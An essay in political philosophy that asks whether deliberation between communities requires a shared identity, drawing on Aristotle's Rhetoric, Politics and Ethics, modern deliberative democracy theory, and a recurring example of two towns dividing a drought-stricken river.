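# Whether deliberation across communities needs a shared identity

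## What might have to be shared

Persuasion means using speech to change what someone believes or chooses, whether through argument, feeling or the hearer's trust in the speaker. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons among people who must decide something and are open to changing their minds. Both are familiar within a community, a group whose members share a way of life, creed, nationality or political allegiance and know that they do. Political philosophers disagree about what can happen between communities. Some hold that people reason together only if they see themselves as the same kind of people, so an outsider can bargain with a community or threaten it but can hardly change its members' minds. Others hold that strangers, who neither know each other nor recognise a shared community, regularly reason together and need much less in common than an identity.

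Part of this disagreement is about what words mean. "Shared identity" can mean at least five different things, and the claim that deliberation "needs" one of them can be strong or weak.

### Persuading and deliberating

A persuader can do all the talking while the audience listens and judges. In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle (384–322 BC) defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case. He adds that a statement is persuasive because there is somebody whom it persuades. Persuasiveness therefore depends on the type of audience as well as the speech, and the same speech may succeed in one town and fail in the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) contrasts rhetoric, which is mostly monologue, with dialectic, the practice of testing claims in debate through question and answer.

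In deliberation, everyone who speaks must also listen, and may be the one who gives way. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define it minimally, as mutual communication in which people weigh their preferences, values and interests on matters of common concern. They intentionally leave approval out of the definition, so that calling deliberation bad is not a contradiction. If the word implied goodwill, it would be true by definition that hostile communities cannot deliberate, and there would be nothing to investigate.

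Not all talk is deliberation. Aristotle observes that nobody deliberates about things that could not be otherwise. Political deliberation also ends in a decision that binds people for a time. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson use this feature to distinguish it from a talk show or an academic seminar.

What counts as a contribution is less settled. Niesen (2025), in *Book review La deliberation politique by Bernard Manin*, reports that the political theorist Manin restricts deliberation to argument in the narrow sense, leaving out negotiation and the disclosure of emotion. Bächtiger and colleagues describe theorists moving the other way, replacing "reasons" with "relevant considerations" and admitting testimony and storytelling. Under the wider definition, people probably need to share less at the start, because a listener can grasp what a dry well means to a family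 without accepting any of the family's views about who owns water.

### An assembly, a theory and a machine

The political speeches that Aristotle analysed belonged to assemblies such as the Athenian one, where all adult male citizens could attend, speak and make proposals. Hansen (1976), in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?*, argues that about 6,000 was a normal attendance in the fourth century BC. The encyclopedia article *Political Assemblies of Athens* gives the number of full citizens as roughly thirty thousand, so about a fifth of them came. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had only limited roles in public life. A herald asked who wished to speak, and any citizen could answer, but usually trained speakers did, according to Cornell College's *Ariadne*, a teaching site on ancient Greek. The assembly then voted. Most historians believe that a simple majority decided, though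 Canevaro (2018), in *Majority rule vs. consensus*, thinks they have rarely examined this belief. Cammack (2020), in *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies*, traced the Greek verb for deliberating from Homer to Aristotle and found that writers almost always applied it to the silent crowd, who reflected inwardly and voted, while the speakers merely advised. In modern terms this was mostly persuasion followed by private reflection, so what Aristotle says about it needs some care when applied to two-way deliberation.

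Deliberative democracy is a modern theory of what makes collective decisions legitimate, or why people who lost the argument should accept the result. It holds that counting votes is not enough. Gutmann and Thompson require free and equal citizens to justify their decisions to one another with reasons that are mutually acceptable and generally accessible, and to leave those decisions open to later challenge. Theories of public reason develop this requirement by specifying what such reasons must look like. Citizens still vote, usually after discussion has failed to produce agreement. The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave an early formula, which Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*, in which citizens justify the terms of their association through public argument and reasoning among equals. Cohen's formula describes citizens who share a commitment to settling common problems by public reasoning,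 though it does not mention common descent or a common faith. Even a theory designed for people who disagree deeply therefore assumes that they have something in common.

A language model is a computer program that answers written questions using patterns learned from a very large body of text. One model can answer people of many creeds and nationalities on the same day without belonging to any of their communities. Its makers can tune it, by further training or instructions, to fit the preferences of chosen people, and it may then sound to them like one of their own. A person who speaks like a member of a group usually belongs to it and shares its needs, but a model can reproduce the group's manner without belonging, and can give advice about a drought without needing water.

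### Two towns and a river

Suppose two towns draw on one river. The upstream town uses the water for orchards, the downstream town uses it for grain, and both drink it. Upstream families tell of the ancestors who dug the first canal, while downstream families tell of the summer when the people upstream closed their sluices and left them with mud. Upstream believers hold that a prophet granted the water to those who live by the spring, but downstream priests teach that running water has no owner. This year there is a drought, and the river carries sixty measures a day. The upstream town wants fifty and the downstream town wants forty, which is thirty more than the river carries. The upstream town could take its fifty, except that its only road to market runs through the downstream town. No higher authority will divide the water for them, and both town councils must accept whatever rule they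 settle on.

Gutmann and Thompson list scarcity of this kind as one source of moral disagreement, since nobody would have to argue about how to distribute an unlimited good. They also hold that an appeal to revelation alone is not a justification, because it gives people outside the faith nothing they can assess. An appeal to the prophet's grant may persuade every household upstream but give the downstream council no reason to accept thirty fewer measures.

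Who takes part changes the problem considerably. In an assembly like those Aristotle describes, the upstream citizens would meet alone and ask what was to their advantage. Aristotle remarks that political speakers never admit to recommending a harmful course, but that they are often not troubled at all by the injustice of enslaving innocent neighbours. The downstream town would enter such a debate only as a topic or a danger. Under the modern ideal of inclusion, as Bächtiger and colleagues state it, those with interests at stake should have a voice, so the downstream town must take part.

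### Five things that people may share

*Perceived similarity* is the listener's belief that the speaker is like them in character, background or values. A downstream grain farmer may warm to an upstream fruit grower because both have always got up before dawn and both dislike lawyers. The belief can be false, and a skilful speaker can create it deliberately.

*Membership of one group* means that the parties believe they belong together, whatever their other differences. This is shared identity in the strict sense. Being alike does not guarantee it. The two farmers are alike but belong to different towns, while the downstream priest and smuggler may have little in common except their town. Nor do members have to know one another. The Athenians met and voted as one people, though none of them can have known more than a fraction of the six thousand men around him.

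Common premises, or *common ground*, are the claims and standards of inference that all parties to an argument accept. Both councils might trust the same river gauge, agree that drinking water comes before orchards, and accept that a rule binding one town must bind the other. People can agree on all of this even if they detest each other, and belonging to the same congregation does not guarantee that they will. Aristotle recommends starting from common premises because some audiences cannot be instructed even with exact knowledge, so a speaker has to argue from notions that everybody already holds.

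Parties have a *common stake* when the outcome matters to all of them, even if their interests conflict. Any water that one town gains is lost to the other, but both suffer if the quarrel closes the road. Aristotle thought that having something at stake improved people's judgement. He says that members of an assembly decide about their own vital interests, so a speaker has only to show that the facts are as he claims. Jurors decide other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction, and are apt to surrender to the litigants instead of judging between them. His point concerns attentiveness, and an upstream citizen with an orchard to lose will check the figures closely, but may check them only for errors that hurt the upstream town.

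*Trust* is the hearer's expectation that the speaker is honest and knows enough about the matter. An essay on the research site Politika raises the question of whether a listener must first be sure that the speaker is not serving only his own interest. The character a speaker shows in the speech, which Aristotle counts among the means of persuasion, can provide such assurance. Other sources of assurance do not depend on personal impressions. Gutmann and Thompson hold that citizens may reasonably rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, provided there is also some independent ground for confidence, such as a record of reliable judgements or an arrangement under which experts check one another. An engineer from a third town whose forecasts of the river have been right for ten years could satisfy both councils without being similar to the members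 of either.

### Impossible, harder, or worse

A person can make three claims about each of these things: that deliberation is impossible without it, that deliberation is easier with it, and that good deliberation ought to rest on it. Each claim needs different evidence. One clear case of people deliberating without a common faith is enough to refute the claim that a common faith is indispensable. Testing whether a common faith makes deliberation easier requires comparing groups that have one with groups that do not. Whether good deliberation ought to rest on a common faith depends on what people owe one another, which comparisons of groups cannot settle on their own.

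In practice, one of these claims can also hold without the others. Something may help a speaker and have no place in good deliberation. Aristotle knew that anger and pity sway judges, and he compared rousing these emotions to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. "Vote with me, I am one of you" may win votes in the same way, without bearing on how much water the grain needs. Conversely, deliberation may go on without something it ought to have. Bächtiger and colleagues treat mutual respect as a standard that every theorist accepts but no meeting fully attains. They explain it partly through the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that each person is owed an "effort at identification", an attempt to see the world from that person's point of view. Black feminist theorists later objected that nobody can fully identify with someone whose background is very different, so one should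 ask people about their experience and attend closely to the answers. Both accounts of respect presuppose that the parties differ from each other.

The first two claims are easy to confuse because the evidence for the weaker one can be striking. Bächtiger and colleagues cite the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who argue that identities and partisan attachments drive how people vote more than opinions on issues do. That claim is about what moves voters in politics as it now works, and it leaves open what argument could do in a setting designed for it. The distinction also appears inside the front cover of an issue on deliberation from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where a 1578 print about the difficulty of ruling a diverse nation has been adapted to describe deliberating in one as "Difficult, But Today Not Impossible".

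Suppose the two towns are considering a plan to leave the fields on both sides dry every second day so that everyone keeps drinking water. The downstream town randomly assigns a hundred of its voters to each of two halls, and in each hall twenty people favour the plan beforehand. In one hall a respected neighbour argues for the plan, and support rises to seventy. In the other a woman from upstream gives the same speech word for word, and support rises to forty. The difference of thirty votes is good evidence that speakers are more persuasive when they belong to the audience's community. But the stranger still doubled support for the plan, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people downstream listen only to their own. Persuasion would be impossible without a shared identity only if strangers could win over nobody, whatever they said and however often they came back. Even if support in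 the second hall had stayed at twenty, the speech might just have been poor.

The false conclusion is also tempting because a speaker who is merely at a disadvantage gets the same result in a majority vote as one who could never have persuaded anybody. If the plan needs a majority in the hall, seventy votes carry it and forty do not. The difference between the two speakers appears only afterwards. The woman from upstream was eleven votes short, and she might win those votes by bringing the gauge readings to a second meeting.

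## How likeness persuades in Aristotle's Rhetoric

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says a speech can persuade through the character the speaker appears to have (*ethos*), the emotions the audience comes to feel (*pathos*) and the argument itself (*logos*). He insists that the art of speaking has no other means of persuasion (1403b). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably arrived at these three because a speech involves a speaker, a listener and a subject, and each can contribute to persuasion in its own way. If a speaker can persuade people by being like them, the likeness has to work through one of the three.

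In most of the passages where likeness appears in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, the speaker needs to know what the audience is like rather than be like it. A reader could still easily mistake the work for a theory of how people persuade their own kind.

### Trusting the speaker

Aristotle writes at 1356a that people believe speakers of good character more readily than others on any question, and that this holds absolutely where exact certainty is impossible and opinions are divided. Political questions are mostly of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation, hearers who cannot assess the advice itself accept it based on their judgment of the adviser. In the quarrel between the two towns, both councils can go by a gauge reading of the river's flow today, whoever reads it out. But they have to rely partly on the person advising them about whether the drought will last another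 year, because no gauge can measure that.

At 1378a Aristotle names three qualities that make a speaker trustworthy: practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill. He derives them from the ways advice goes wrong. An adviser without practical wisdom forms a false opinion. One who is wise but not virtuous may see the truth and keep quiet about it. One who is wise and virtuous but does not care about the hearers may fail to recommend the course he knows to be best. Aristotle holds that these are the only cases, and concludes that anyone who seems to have all three qualities will inspire trust.

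Aristotle asks a speaker to appear competent, virtuous and well disposed to the audience, but he does not list likeness as a separate requirement. An upstream engineer could strike a downstream council as having all three qualities even if she resembled its members in no other way. Likeness can still help a speaker appear virtuous and well disposed. To appear virtuous, a speaker has to meet the audience's idea of virtue, which is partly local. Aristotle mentions at 1367a that the Spartans admired long hair as the mark of a free man, because it is hard to do menial work with long hair. To appear well disposed, a speaker has to convey friendly feeling, which Aristotle explains partly through what friends have in common.

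He also restricts ethos to the trust that the speech itself produces, excluding what people thought of the speaker beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even a person of outstanding virtue would have to present herself as virtuous in what she says. Aristotle treats witnesses and written contracts as things that a speaker merely finds and uses. Membership of the audience's community seems to belong with them, since the audience usually knows about it before the speech begins. He could still have thought that membership affects persuasion. He left prior reputation out because he was describing a skill, and studying rhetoric cannot change where a speaker was born. His account of ethos therefore shows how a stranger could earn trust, but not how much less trust the stranger would start with than a neighbour.

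### Friends, rivals and people one pities

Emotions matter to a speaker because they change judgements. Aristotle observes that people who feel friendly towards a man on trial think he has done little or no wrong, while people who feel hostile think the opposite (1377b–1378a). He adds that the audience's frame of mind is particularly important in lawsuits, and the speaker's apparent character in political speaking. His remarks about likeness and emotion therefore support only limited conclusions about deliberation, since they are mainly useful in court.

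Aristotle defines friendly feeling as wishing someone what you believe to be good, for that person's sake and not your own, and being inclined to bring it about (1380b-1381a). A friend shares your pleasure in good things and your pain in unpleasant ones. He infers that people are friends if the same things are good and bad for them, since each then wishes for the other what he wishes for himself. This agreement about what is good and bad does not require people to have the same background. An orchard grower and a grain farmer who both think a thirsty child worse than a lost harvest would share some of it, even if they prayed at different temples.

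Further on, at 1381b, Aristotle does say that people feel friendly towards those who resemble them in character and occupation, provided the others do not get in their way or make a living from the same source. Otherwise, he says, it is a case of "potter against potter". People who are alike in wanting the same scarce thing tend to become rivals. The two towns live off one river, so an upstream speaker who told the downstream farmers that he too worked the land and needed water for it would be reminding them why they were quarrelling.

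Pity depends on likeness more directly. At 1386a Aristotle says that people pity those who are like them in age, character, disposition, social standing or birth, because it seems more likely that the same misfortune could happen to them too. Likeness here is evidence of a shared danger. When the likeness is too close, however, terror tends to drive out pity. Aristotle says that Amasis did not weep when he saw his son being led to death, which was terrible to him, but did weep when he saw a friend begging. Pity does not always require likeness. At 1390a Aristotle says that the young feel pity out of kindness, while the old feel it out of weakness, because they imagine that whatever happens to anyone else could easily happen to them.

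A speaker can therefore choose which likeness the audience notices. Dying fruit trees may mean little to people who have never owned one. But if the woman from upstream describes an empty cistern in a house with small children, parents downstream can picture it in their own homes. She has made her hearers feel a danger that both towns face, without making herself or her town more like theirs in any general way.

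Closeness can also work against a speaker from outside. Aristotle's definition of anger at 1378a, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, covers undeserved slights to oneself "or those near to one". The downstream families who still talk of the summer when upstream closed the sluices have such a grievance, and an upstream speaker would have to deal with it before they would weigh anything else she said. Aristotle thought this was possible because he held that emotions follow what people believe about their situation. Angry people believe that someone slighted them without having the right to do so, and a speaker who changes that belief can reduce the anger. If the sluices closed that summer because a gate had broken, and the speaker has the repair records, she can use them to argue that the closure was not a slight.

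### Starting from what the audience accepts

Aristotle regarded argument as the core of persuasion, since people are most persuaded when they think a point has been demonstrated. The arguments of public speech start from *endoxa*, opinions accepted by everyone, by most people or by the wise. The deductive form of such an argument is the *enthymeme*. To construct one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a speaker looks for premises the audience already holds and shows that the conclusion follows from them. If the hearers form their beliefs rationally, they will accept the conclusion once they see that their own opinions support it.

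An enthymeme is usually short because the audience fills in part of it. Aristotle says at 1357a that a speaker can show that a man named Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize just by saying that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the prize there is a crown. A visitor who had never heard of the games would miss the point unless the speaker added a sentence about the prize.

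Listeners cannot always supply a missing sentence so easily. Suppose an upstream speaker says, "The fields should lie dry every second day, for otherwise our wells will fail." The unstated premise is that drinking water matters more than crops, and both councils accept it. Suppose he says instead, "The water is ours, for the prophet gave it to us." People upstream add the missing premise without noticing, but people downstream reject it. Stating it would only show them where they disagree. Aristotle says in the same passage that arguments will fail to win assent if people do not generally believe their premises. He does not say that speaker and audience must agree about everything else, or even that the speaker must believe the premise himself.

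Argument from accepted premises is also useful where trust is low. Pupils can learn from a teacher only if they assume that the teacher is not deceiving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Aristotle doubted whether audiences could assume this in partisan and sometimes hostile debates, where the speaker may belong to the opposing side. A speaker they distrust can still ask them to reason from what they already believe, because they don't have to take those beliefs on his word. If this is right, argument is the means of persuasion a stranger can use when ethos fails, and the enthymeme suits divided audiences better than one might expect from its dependence on shared opinion.

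How much the parties must share also depends on how strict an enthymeme is. Aristotle calls it a *sullogismos*, a deduction in which the conclusion follows from the premises. Burnyeat, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia says many scholars have accepted, argued that it could be a deduction only "of a kind", with steps that are reasonable but not logically valid. If a step is valid, anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. If it is only reasonable, the audience must also share the speaker's sense of what usually follows from what, and communities with different experience may not share it. People who have lived through three short droughts may find it reasonable to infer that the current one will be short, while people who remember a long drought may not.

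Aristotle's other form of argument, the *example*, does rely on likeness, but between cases. He illustrates it at 1357b with Dionysius, who is asking for a bodyguard. Peisistratus and Theagenes of Megara each asked for one and then made himself a despot, so Dionysius is probably planning the same. The argument is no weaker because the men came from different cities. It needs an audience that knows the earlier cases and sees that they resemble the present one. A story about how two distant valleys once shared a river could persuade both councils without making them feel closer to each other.

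Maxims, which are general statements about how to live, come closest to simply telling people what they think. Aristotle explains at 1395b that audiences enjoy hearing someone state as a general truth what they already believe from their own particular case. A man with bad neighbours, for example, will agree with anyone who says that nothing is more annoying than neighbours. The speaker therefore has to guess what opinions his hearers hold, and on what subjects, and state them in general form. The maxim about neighbours would please audiences in either town, but it would not help settle how much water each should have. Aristotle thinks the greater advantage of maxims is that they display the speaker's moral principles. Sound maxims make his character appear sound, so agreeing with the audience's opinions also becomes a source of ethos.

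### Learning what a city values

In Book I, chapter 8, Aristotle says that understanding the forms of government is the most important qualification for persuading audiences and speaking well on public affairs. All people respond to considerations of their interest, he says, and their interest lies in preserving the established order. At 1366a he names the end that people pursue under each constitution: freedom in a democracy, wealth in an oligarchy, the preservation of education and national institutions in an aristocracy, and the protection of the tyrant in a tyranny. A speaker needs to know the moral character of each constitution, because it provides the most effective means of persuasion there. Someone proposing to repair the city walls might therefore need to tell a democracy that the repairs would protect its citizens' freedom, and an oligarchy that they would protect its citizens'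 property.

This is the closest Aristotle comes to saying that persuasion depends on a community's identity, but it is also advice about something an outsider can learn. He says that governments, like individuals, reveal their character in their deliberate choices, and anyone can observe these. He had reason to think so, since he came from Stagira in northern Greece and lived in Athens as a resident foreigner, without a citizen's right to address the assembly whose oratory he was analysing. A community's values may be hard to understand from outside, and a speaker who belongs to it will usually make fewer mistakes about them. Aristotle's method rests on the assumption that this difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge and that study reduces it.

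The remark about praising Athenians has the same structure. In his discussion of speeches of praise, such as funeral orations, Aristotle cites Socrates as saying that it is not difficult to praise the Athenians to an Athenian audience (1367b). He immediately extends the point to other audiences, saying that the speaker must attribute to his hero whatever quality the hearers esteem, whether they are Scythians, Spartans or philosophers. The remark therefore does not mean that people applaud only what flatters their own group. To Aristotle's Athenian students the Scythians were foreigners beyond the Black Sea, and philosophers are not a nation. In Plato's *Menexenus*, where Socrates makes the remark, he contrasts this easy task with praising Athenians to Peloponnesians, which he says would take a good orator.

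Another explanation for the ease, besides shared identity, is that an audience listening to praise of itself has nothing to decide or give up. Downstream farmers may cheer an upstream speaker who praises their grain, but still vote against giving up any water. Aristotle says, however, that praise is akin to urging a course of action, and that a speaker can turn one into the other by changing the wording. The upstream speaker could praise the farmers' grandparents for sharing their wells in an earlier drought, and then propose that the farmers do the same. She would be appealing to the downstream town's pride in itself without claiming to belong to the town.

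The remark about character at 1390a is more general. After describing the young and the old, Aristotle concludes that people always think well of speeches that are adapted to their own character and reflect it. He adds that we can now see how to adapt both our speeches and ourselves to an audience. He portrays the old unkindly, as people who have often been deceived, never state anything without a "perhaps", care more for what is useful than for what is noble, and live by memory more than hope. A speaker of thirty could give a speech adapted to them, which would presumably make modest claims, recall earlier droughts and dwell on what the plan would save.

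It follows that the speaker need not already be like the audience, since a speaker who was would have nothing to adapt. The Greek is plainer than the translation on this point, because the verb in the last clause means "appear." By using such speeches, speakers make both themselves and their speeches appear to be of that character. The speech produces the perceived similarity. In the twentieth century, the critic Kenneth Burke built a theory of persuasion on identification between speaker and audience, but Aristotle's remark is narrower. He says that everybody welcomes speeches of this kind, not that people reject every other kind.

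### Whether likeness is indispensable

In the *Rhetoric*, speakers can persuade people who are unlike them. Aristotle advises speakers to adapt themselves to their hearers, which rules out a requirement of real likeness. He also treats apparent wisdom, virtue and goodwill as sufficient for trust (1378a), which counts against even the weaker requirement that hearers believe the speaker resembles them. For example, a downstream farmer may think an upstream official honest because she once returned an overpayment that nobody had noticed, even if he still finds her accent, religion and readiness to sue quite foreign.

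The defender might answer that the farmer now sees her as sharing his regard for honesty, so they are alike after all. In that sense the claim is probably true but nearly trivial, because any successful argument or display of character has to meet some standard the hearer holds. If meeting that standard counts as being alike, then "people are persuaded only by those like them" means roughly that people are persuaded only by what they find persuasive. The more interesting claim is that persuasion requires a likeness that exists apart from the speech and its reasons, and none of these passages supports that claim.

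Aristotle also says at 1355a that people in general have a sufficient natural instinct for truth and usually arrive at it, and that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites. If the wrong side wins, he blames the speakers. His advice to argue from notions that everybody holds would make little sense if every community accepted only its own. He may be too confident that truth will prevail, and he qualifies this himself. He says at 1355b that rhetoric cannot guarantee success, just as medicine cannot make every patient healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions bias, partisanship and stubbornness among the traits of an audience that rhetoric cannot change. A partisan crowd might well refuse to listen to any outsider, but Aristotle's comparison with medicine implies that such a crowd is a hard case, not that every audience is like it.

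Aristotle contrasts assembly members, who judge their own affairs, with jurors, who judge other people's. This suggests that a common stake improves debate. In court, he says at 1354b, "to conciliate the listener is what pays". Many cities therefore forbade irrelevant speaking there, whereas assemblies could guard against it themselves. If he is right, being liked helps a speaker most when the audience has least to lose. The upstream speaker's accent should then be less of a handicap in a council whose wells are failing than before a jury from a town with plenty of rain.

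Aristotle weakens this argument on the same page when he says that members of assemblies, like jurors, often let friendship, hatred or self-interest obscure their view of the truth. The citizens of an assembly also had a common stake partly because they belonged to one city, whose other bonds he describes in the *Politics* and the *Ethics*. Comparing the assembly with the court therefore cannot show whether a common stake would have the same effect without those bonds.

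Greek history provides some evidence on that, because cities sent envoys to address one another's assemblies. Rorty (2011), in *Aristotle on the Virtues of Rhetoric*, counts the speeches that the historian Thucydides reconstructed among the sources of Aristotle's advice, and Thucydides reports several such speeches by envoys. In 433 BC envoys from Corcyra, which had no alliance with Athens, asked the Athenian assembly for help against Corinth. They appealed mainly to Athenian interest, arguing that war was coming and that Athens would be in danger if Corcyra's large navy fell to an enemy. The Corinthians spoke against them. According to Thucydides, the Athenians leaned towards Corinth at their first meeting, changed their minds at a second, and made a defensive alliance with Corcyra. A speaker from outside the community could evidently win over an Athenian assembly on a question of war. However,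 the Corcyraeans were fellow Greeks who worshipped the same gods, so the two sides were not complete strangers.

### Winning or reasoned judgement

Scholars disagree about what the *Rhetoric* is for, and the answer affects how much its remarks about likeness can prove. On one view it is a practical handbook for speakers who want to win. Bartlett and Behnegar, in *Political Rhetoric in Theory and Practice*, compare rhetoric raised to an art with a loaded gun, which people can use for vicious or virtuous ends. Aristotle's definition of rhetoric as the ability to see what is persuasive in each case supports this view, since that ability is equally useful to both sides. Rorty emphasises that skill in persuasion does not give speakers knowledge of what is true or best for the audience. They may judge it best to support a good cause with attractive but shoddy considerations. But she does not conclude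 that decent people should avoid rhetoric, because without it, she writes, even practical wisdom "can be tragically helpless".

Other scholars think that Aristotle aimed at a better kind of persuasion. He opens the Rhetoric by attacking earlier writers for teaching people to speak "outside the subject". The Stanford Encyclopedia draws a minimal standard from his complaint about jurors who surrender to the litigants, namely that a speech should lead the audience to a judgement about the question before them. On this view, rhetoric can serve any cause but should not use every method, and it aims at something like a reasoned judgement. Aristotle also covers fallacious arguments, but this does not refute the view, because speakers need to recognise their opponents' fallacies.

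Aristotle seems to change his mind about emotion, which is the main difficulty for any single account. Lauritzen, in *Persuading Through Pity and Fear*, contrasts the moralising attack at the start of Book I with the pragmatic and apparently amoral tone of the rest, especially Book II. In the first chapter Aristotle condemns arousing anger and pity, and in the second he lists emotion among the proper means of persuasion. Older scholars suspected two authors, a clumsy editor or an early chapter written under Plato's influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, more recent scholars try to reconcile the chapters. Rapp and Dow argue, in different ways, that Aristotle objected to ready-made emotional devices that had nothing to do with the case. Sprute and Schütrumpf think that the first chapter describes speaking in a well-ordered city and the second what speakers need in worse ones. The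 reconciling accounts fit the text better, since Aristotle refers back to the first chapter in the second and shows no sign of noticing a conflict.

If the Rhetoric is a handbook for winning, its remarks on likeness are observations about what moved Greek audiences, and experiments can check whether other audiences respond in the same way. An upstream speaker with cousins in the grain country should then mention them if it will gain her votes. If she has no cousins there, she would find no reason in the handbook not to invent some, except that she might be caught. Evidence that likeness wins votes would show at most that it makes persuasion easier, not that deliberation ought to rest on it.

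If the *Rhetoric* is about reasoned judgement, the speaker may appeal to likeness only where it bears on the question. Rapp and Dow differ about how strict this condition is. Rapp treats arguments as central and gives character and emotion mostly a supporting role, so a speaker might mention her cousins to get a hearing and then rest her case on the gauge readings. Dow requires each means of persuasion to provide a good ground for conviction in its own right. Mentioning the cousins would then have to provide evidence of something, perhaps that she knows how much water grain needs, or that her own family will suffer if her figures are wrong. An engineer with no relatives downstream could provide the same evidence by publishing her measurements and staking her fee on them.

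## What Aristotle's citizens have in common

The audience in the *Rhetoric* already lives in one city under one set of laws. If citizens listen to each other only because they belong together, Aristotle's advice to speakers may work only inside a community. His remarks in the *Politics* and the *Nicomachean Ethics* on what citizens have to share at first seem hard to reconcile. He says a city has to consist of unlike people, and that many unlike people may judge better together than a few good ones. But he also says that people of different stock tend to fight until they have grown together.

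### People who differ in kind

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that the ruling class of the ideal city should hold wives, children and property in common, because the more united a city is, the better. Aristotle replies in the *Politics* (1261a) that a city which kept becoming more united would turn into a household and then into a single person, so the greatest unity would destroy it. He says that a city consists of different kinds of people and does not form from people who are alike. He contrasts it with a military alliance, which is useful for its numbers even if the allies are all the same.

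The differences Aristotle has in mind are mostly differences of function. A city aims to be self-sufficient, so it needs farmers as well as shoemakers. He later compares citizens to sailors (1276b), who row, steer or keep a lookout but all want a safe voyage. A shoemaker and a farmer can do different work and still have the same gods and the same native town. Aristotle's argument therefore counts against requiring citizens to be alike, but not against requiring them to belong to one people. He also says that education should unite the plurality and make it a community (1263b), and he mentions customs such as the common meals at Sparta.

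### Many unlike judges

At 1281a–b Aristotle considers whether the many should have authority instead of the few best. He says that each of the many may be an ordinary person, but together they may be better than the few, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner that one person pays for. When they judge music and poetry, some understand one part and some another, and among them they understand the whole. The argument depends on their being different, since a feast improves little if every guest brings the same dish. Aristotle similarly says at 1298b that common people and notables deliberate better together.

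Aristotle says it is unclear whether pooling judgements works in every democracy, and that it cannot work for every body of people, since some differ little from animals. Differences also improve a group's judgement only if its members have some reason to contribute what they know honestly, a condition he leaves unstated. People judging a play together meet it because they are all trying to judge the play. Upstream growers know how much water an orchard can lose before the trees die, and downstream farmers know the same about grain, so people at a joint meeting of the two towns would together know more than either council does. But growers who expect to lose water by giving an honest figure may exaggerate how much their trees need.

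### Difference of stock

At 1303a Aristotle lists difference of stock among the causes of *stasis*, or faction, a word that covers anything from personal feuds to attempts to overthrow the constitution. He says that a city does not form in a day or from any chance crowd, and that most cities that took in outsiders, at their foundation or later, have suffered faction. One of his eight examples is Sybaris, where the Achaean settlers came to outnumber their Troezenian co-founders and drove them out. The people of Zancle took in Samians, who then expelled them. After the fall of the tyrants, the citizens of Syracuse gave citizenship to foreigners and mercenaries, and then fought them.

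Aristotle's list of eight cities where groups fought is probably his best evidence for the view that citizens need a shared identity, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of the groups were Greeks from different cities, who fought despite sharing a language and gods. Some also had other reasons to fight. The Sybarites who joined the colony at Thurii thought the land belonged to them and demanded too much of it, which could have caused a quarrel even among relatives. Aristotle also lists only cities where groups fought. He leaves out Athens, though he mentions elsewhere that Cleisthenes enrolled many foreigners and slaves in its tribes (1275b).

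The danger of faction from difference of stock is also temporary. In Jowett's translation, faction arises when groups "do not at once acquire a common spirit". In William Ellis's older translation of the *Politics*, it threatens until their differences are "blended together and undistinguishable". The Greek verb means "breathe together", which is closer to Jowett's version, since people can breathe together and remain distinct. Aristotle does not say how long this takes. He calls virtue and vice the greatest opposition in a city, with wealth and poverty next, and notes that the people of Athens's harbour were more democratic than those in the city itself. Difference of stock is one of many divisions that he expects citizens to live with.

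### Agreement about what to do

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls concord (*homonoia*), the opposite of faction, the chief aim of lawgivers (1155a). He distinguishes it from shared opinion, which even strangers can have (IX.6). Agreeing about astronomy, for example, does not put people in concord. Citizens are in concord when they agree about their common interest, choose the same course and carry it out. They might all decide to elect their magistrates or to ally with Sparta.

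The matter must also be one in which both sides can get what they want. Aristotle mentions the brothers in Euripides's *Phoenician Women*, who both think that one man should rule Thebes, but are at war because each means himself. The towns on the river are in the same position as long as each thinks "we should have the water". They would be in concord if both councils chose a rule that cut each town's demand by a third in a drought, from a total of ninety measures to the sixty that the river carries. Upstream believers could see the rule as generosity with the prophet's gift, and downstream priests could see it as fair use of water that nobody owns.

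Aristotle says that concord seems to be the friendship that prevails in cities. Later writers use *civic friendship* for goodwill and practical agreement among citizens who need not know or resemble one another. Aristotle thinks it still depends on their character, and that bad people cannot keep it up because each tries to take more than his share of the profits and do less of the work, while watching his neighbour to stop him doing the same.

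Concord is also usually a result of deliberation. If the councils had to agree about the water before they could reason together, they would have nothing left to discuss. Beforehand, they need something closer to goodwill, which Aristotle says people can feel even towards strangers (1166b).

### The people Aristotle left out

Aristotle defines a citizen as someone who may take part in deliberating or judging. In Athens this left out most adults, since women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. He thinks the best city would exclude craftsmen too, because nobody can practise virtue while living a craftsman's life (1278a). He also claims that slaves entirely lack the capacity to deliberate, and that women have it but without authority (1260a).

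These claims are false, and Aristotle's own arguments suggest what the people he excluded could have added to an assembly. He says that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, and that a guest judges a feast better than the cook. By the same reasoning, the women who ran Athenian households could have judged a law on grain prices. He also warns that a city which excludes many poor people from office will be full of enemies, and people resent being excluded for other reasons too. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland and became a famous orator who persuaded free audiences. *Slavery and Oratory* describes how he took up and transformed classical rhetoric, which Aristotle had taught to free men.

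The argument for many judges therefore still holds when the people Athens excluded are counted in, and is probably stronger. Aristotle's reliance on a common stake is harder to defend, because part of what Athenian citizens had in common was the benefit of other people's forced labour. An assembly that included slaves would have had to debate slavery, on which masters and slaves had opposed interests. Excluding slaves kept that conflict out of the assembly but did not settle it.

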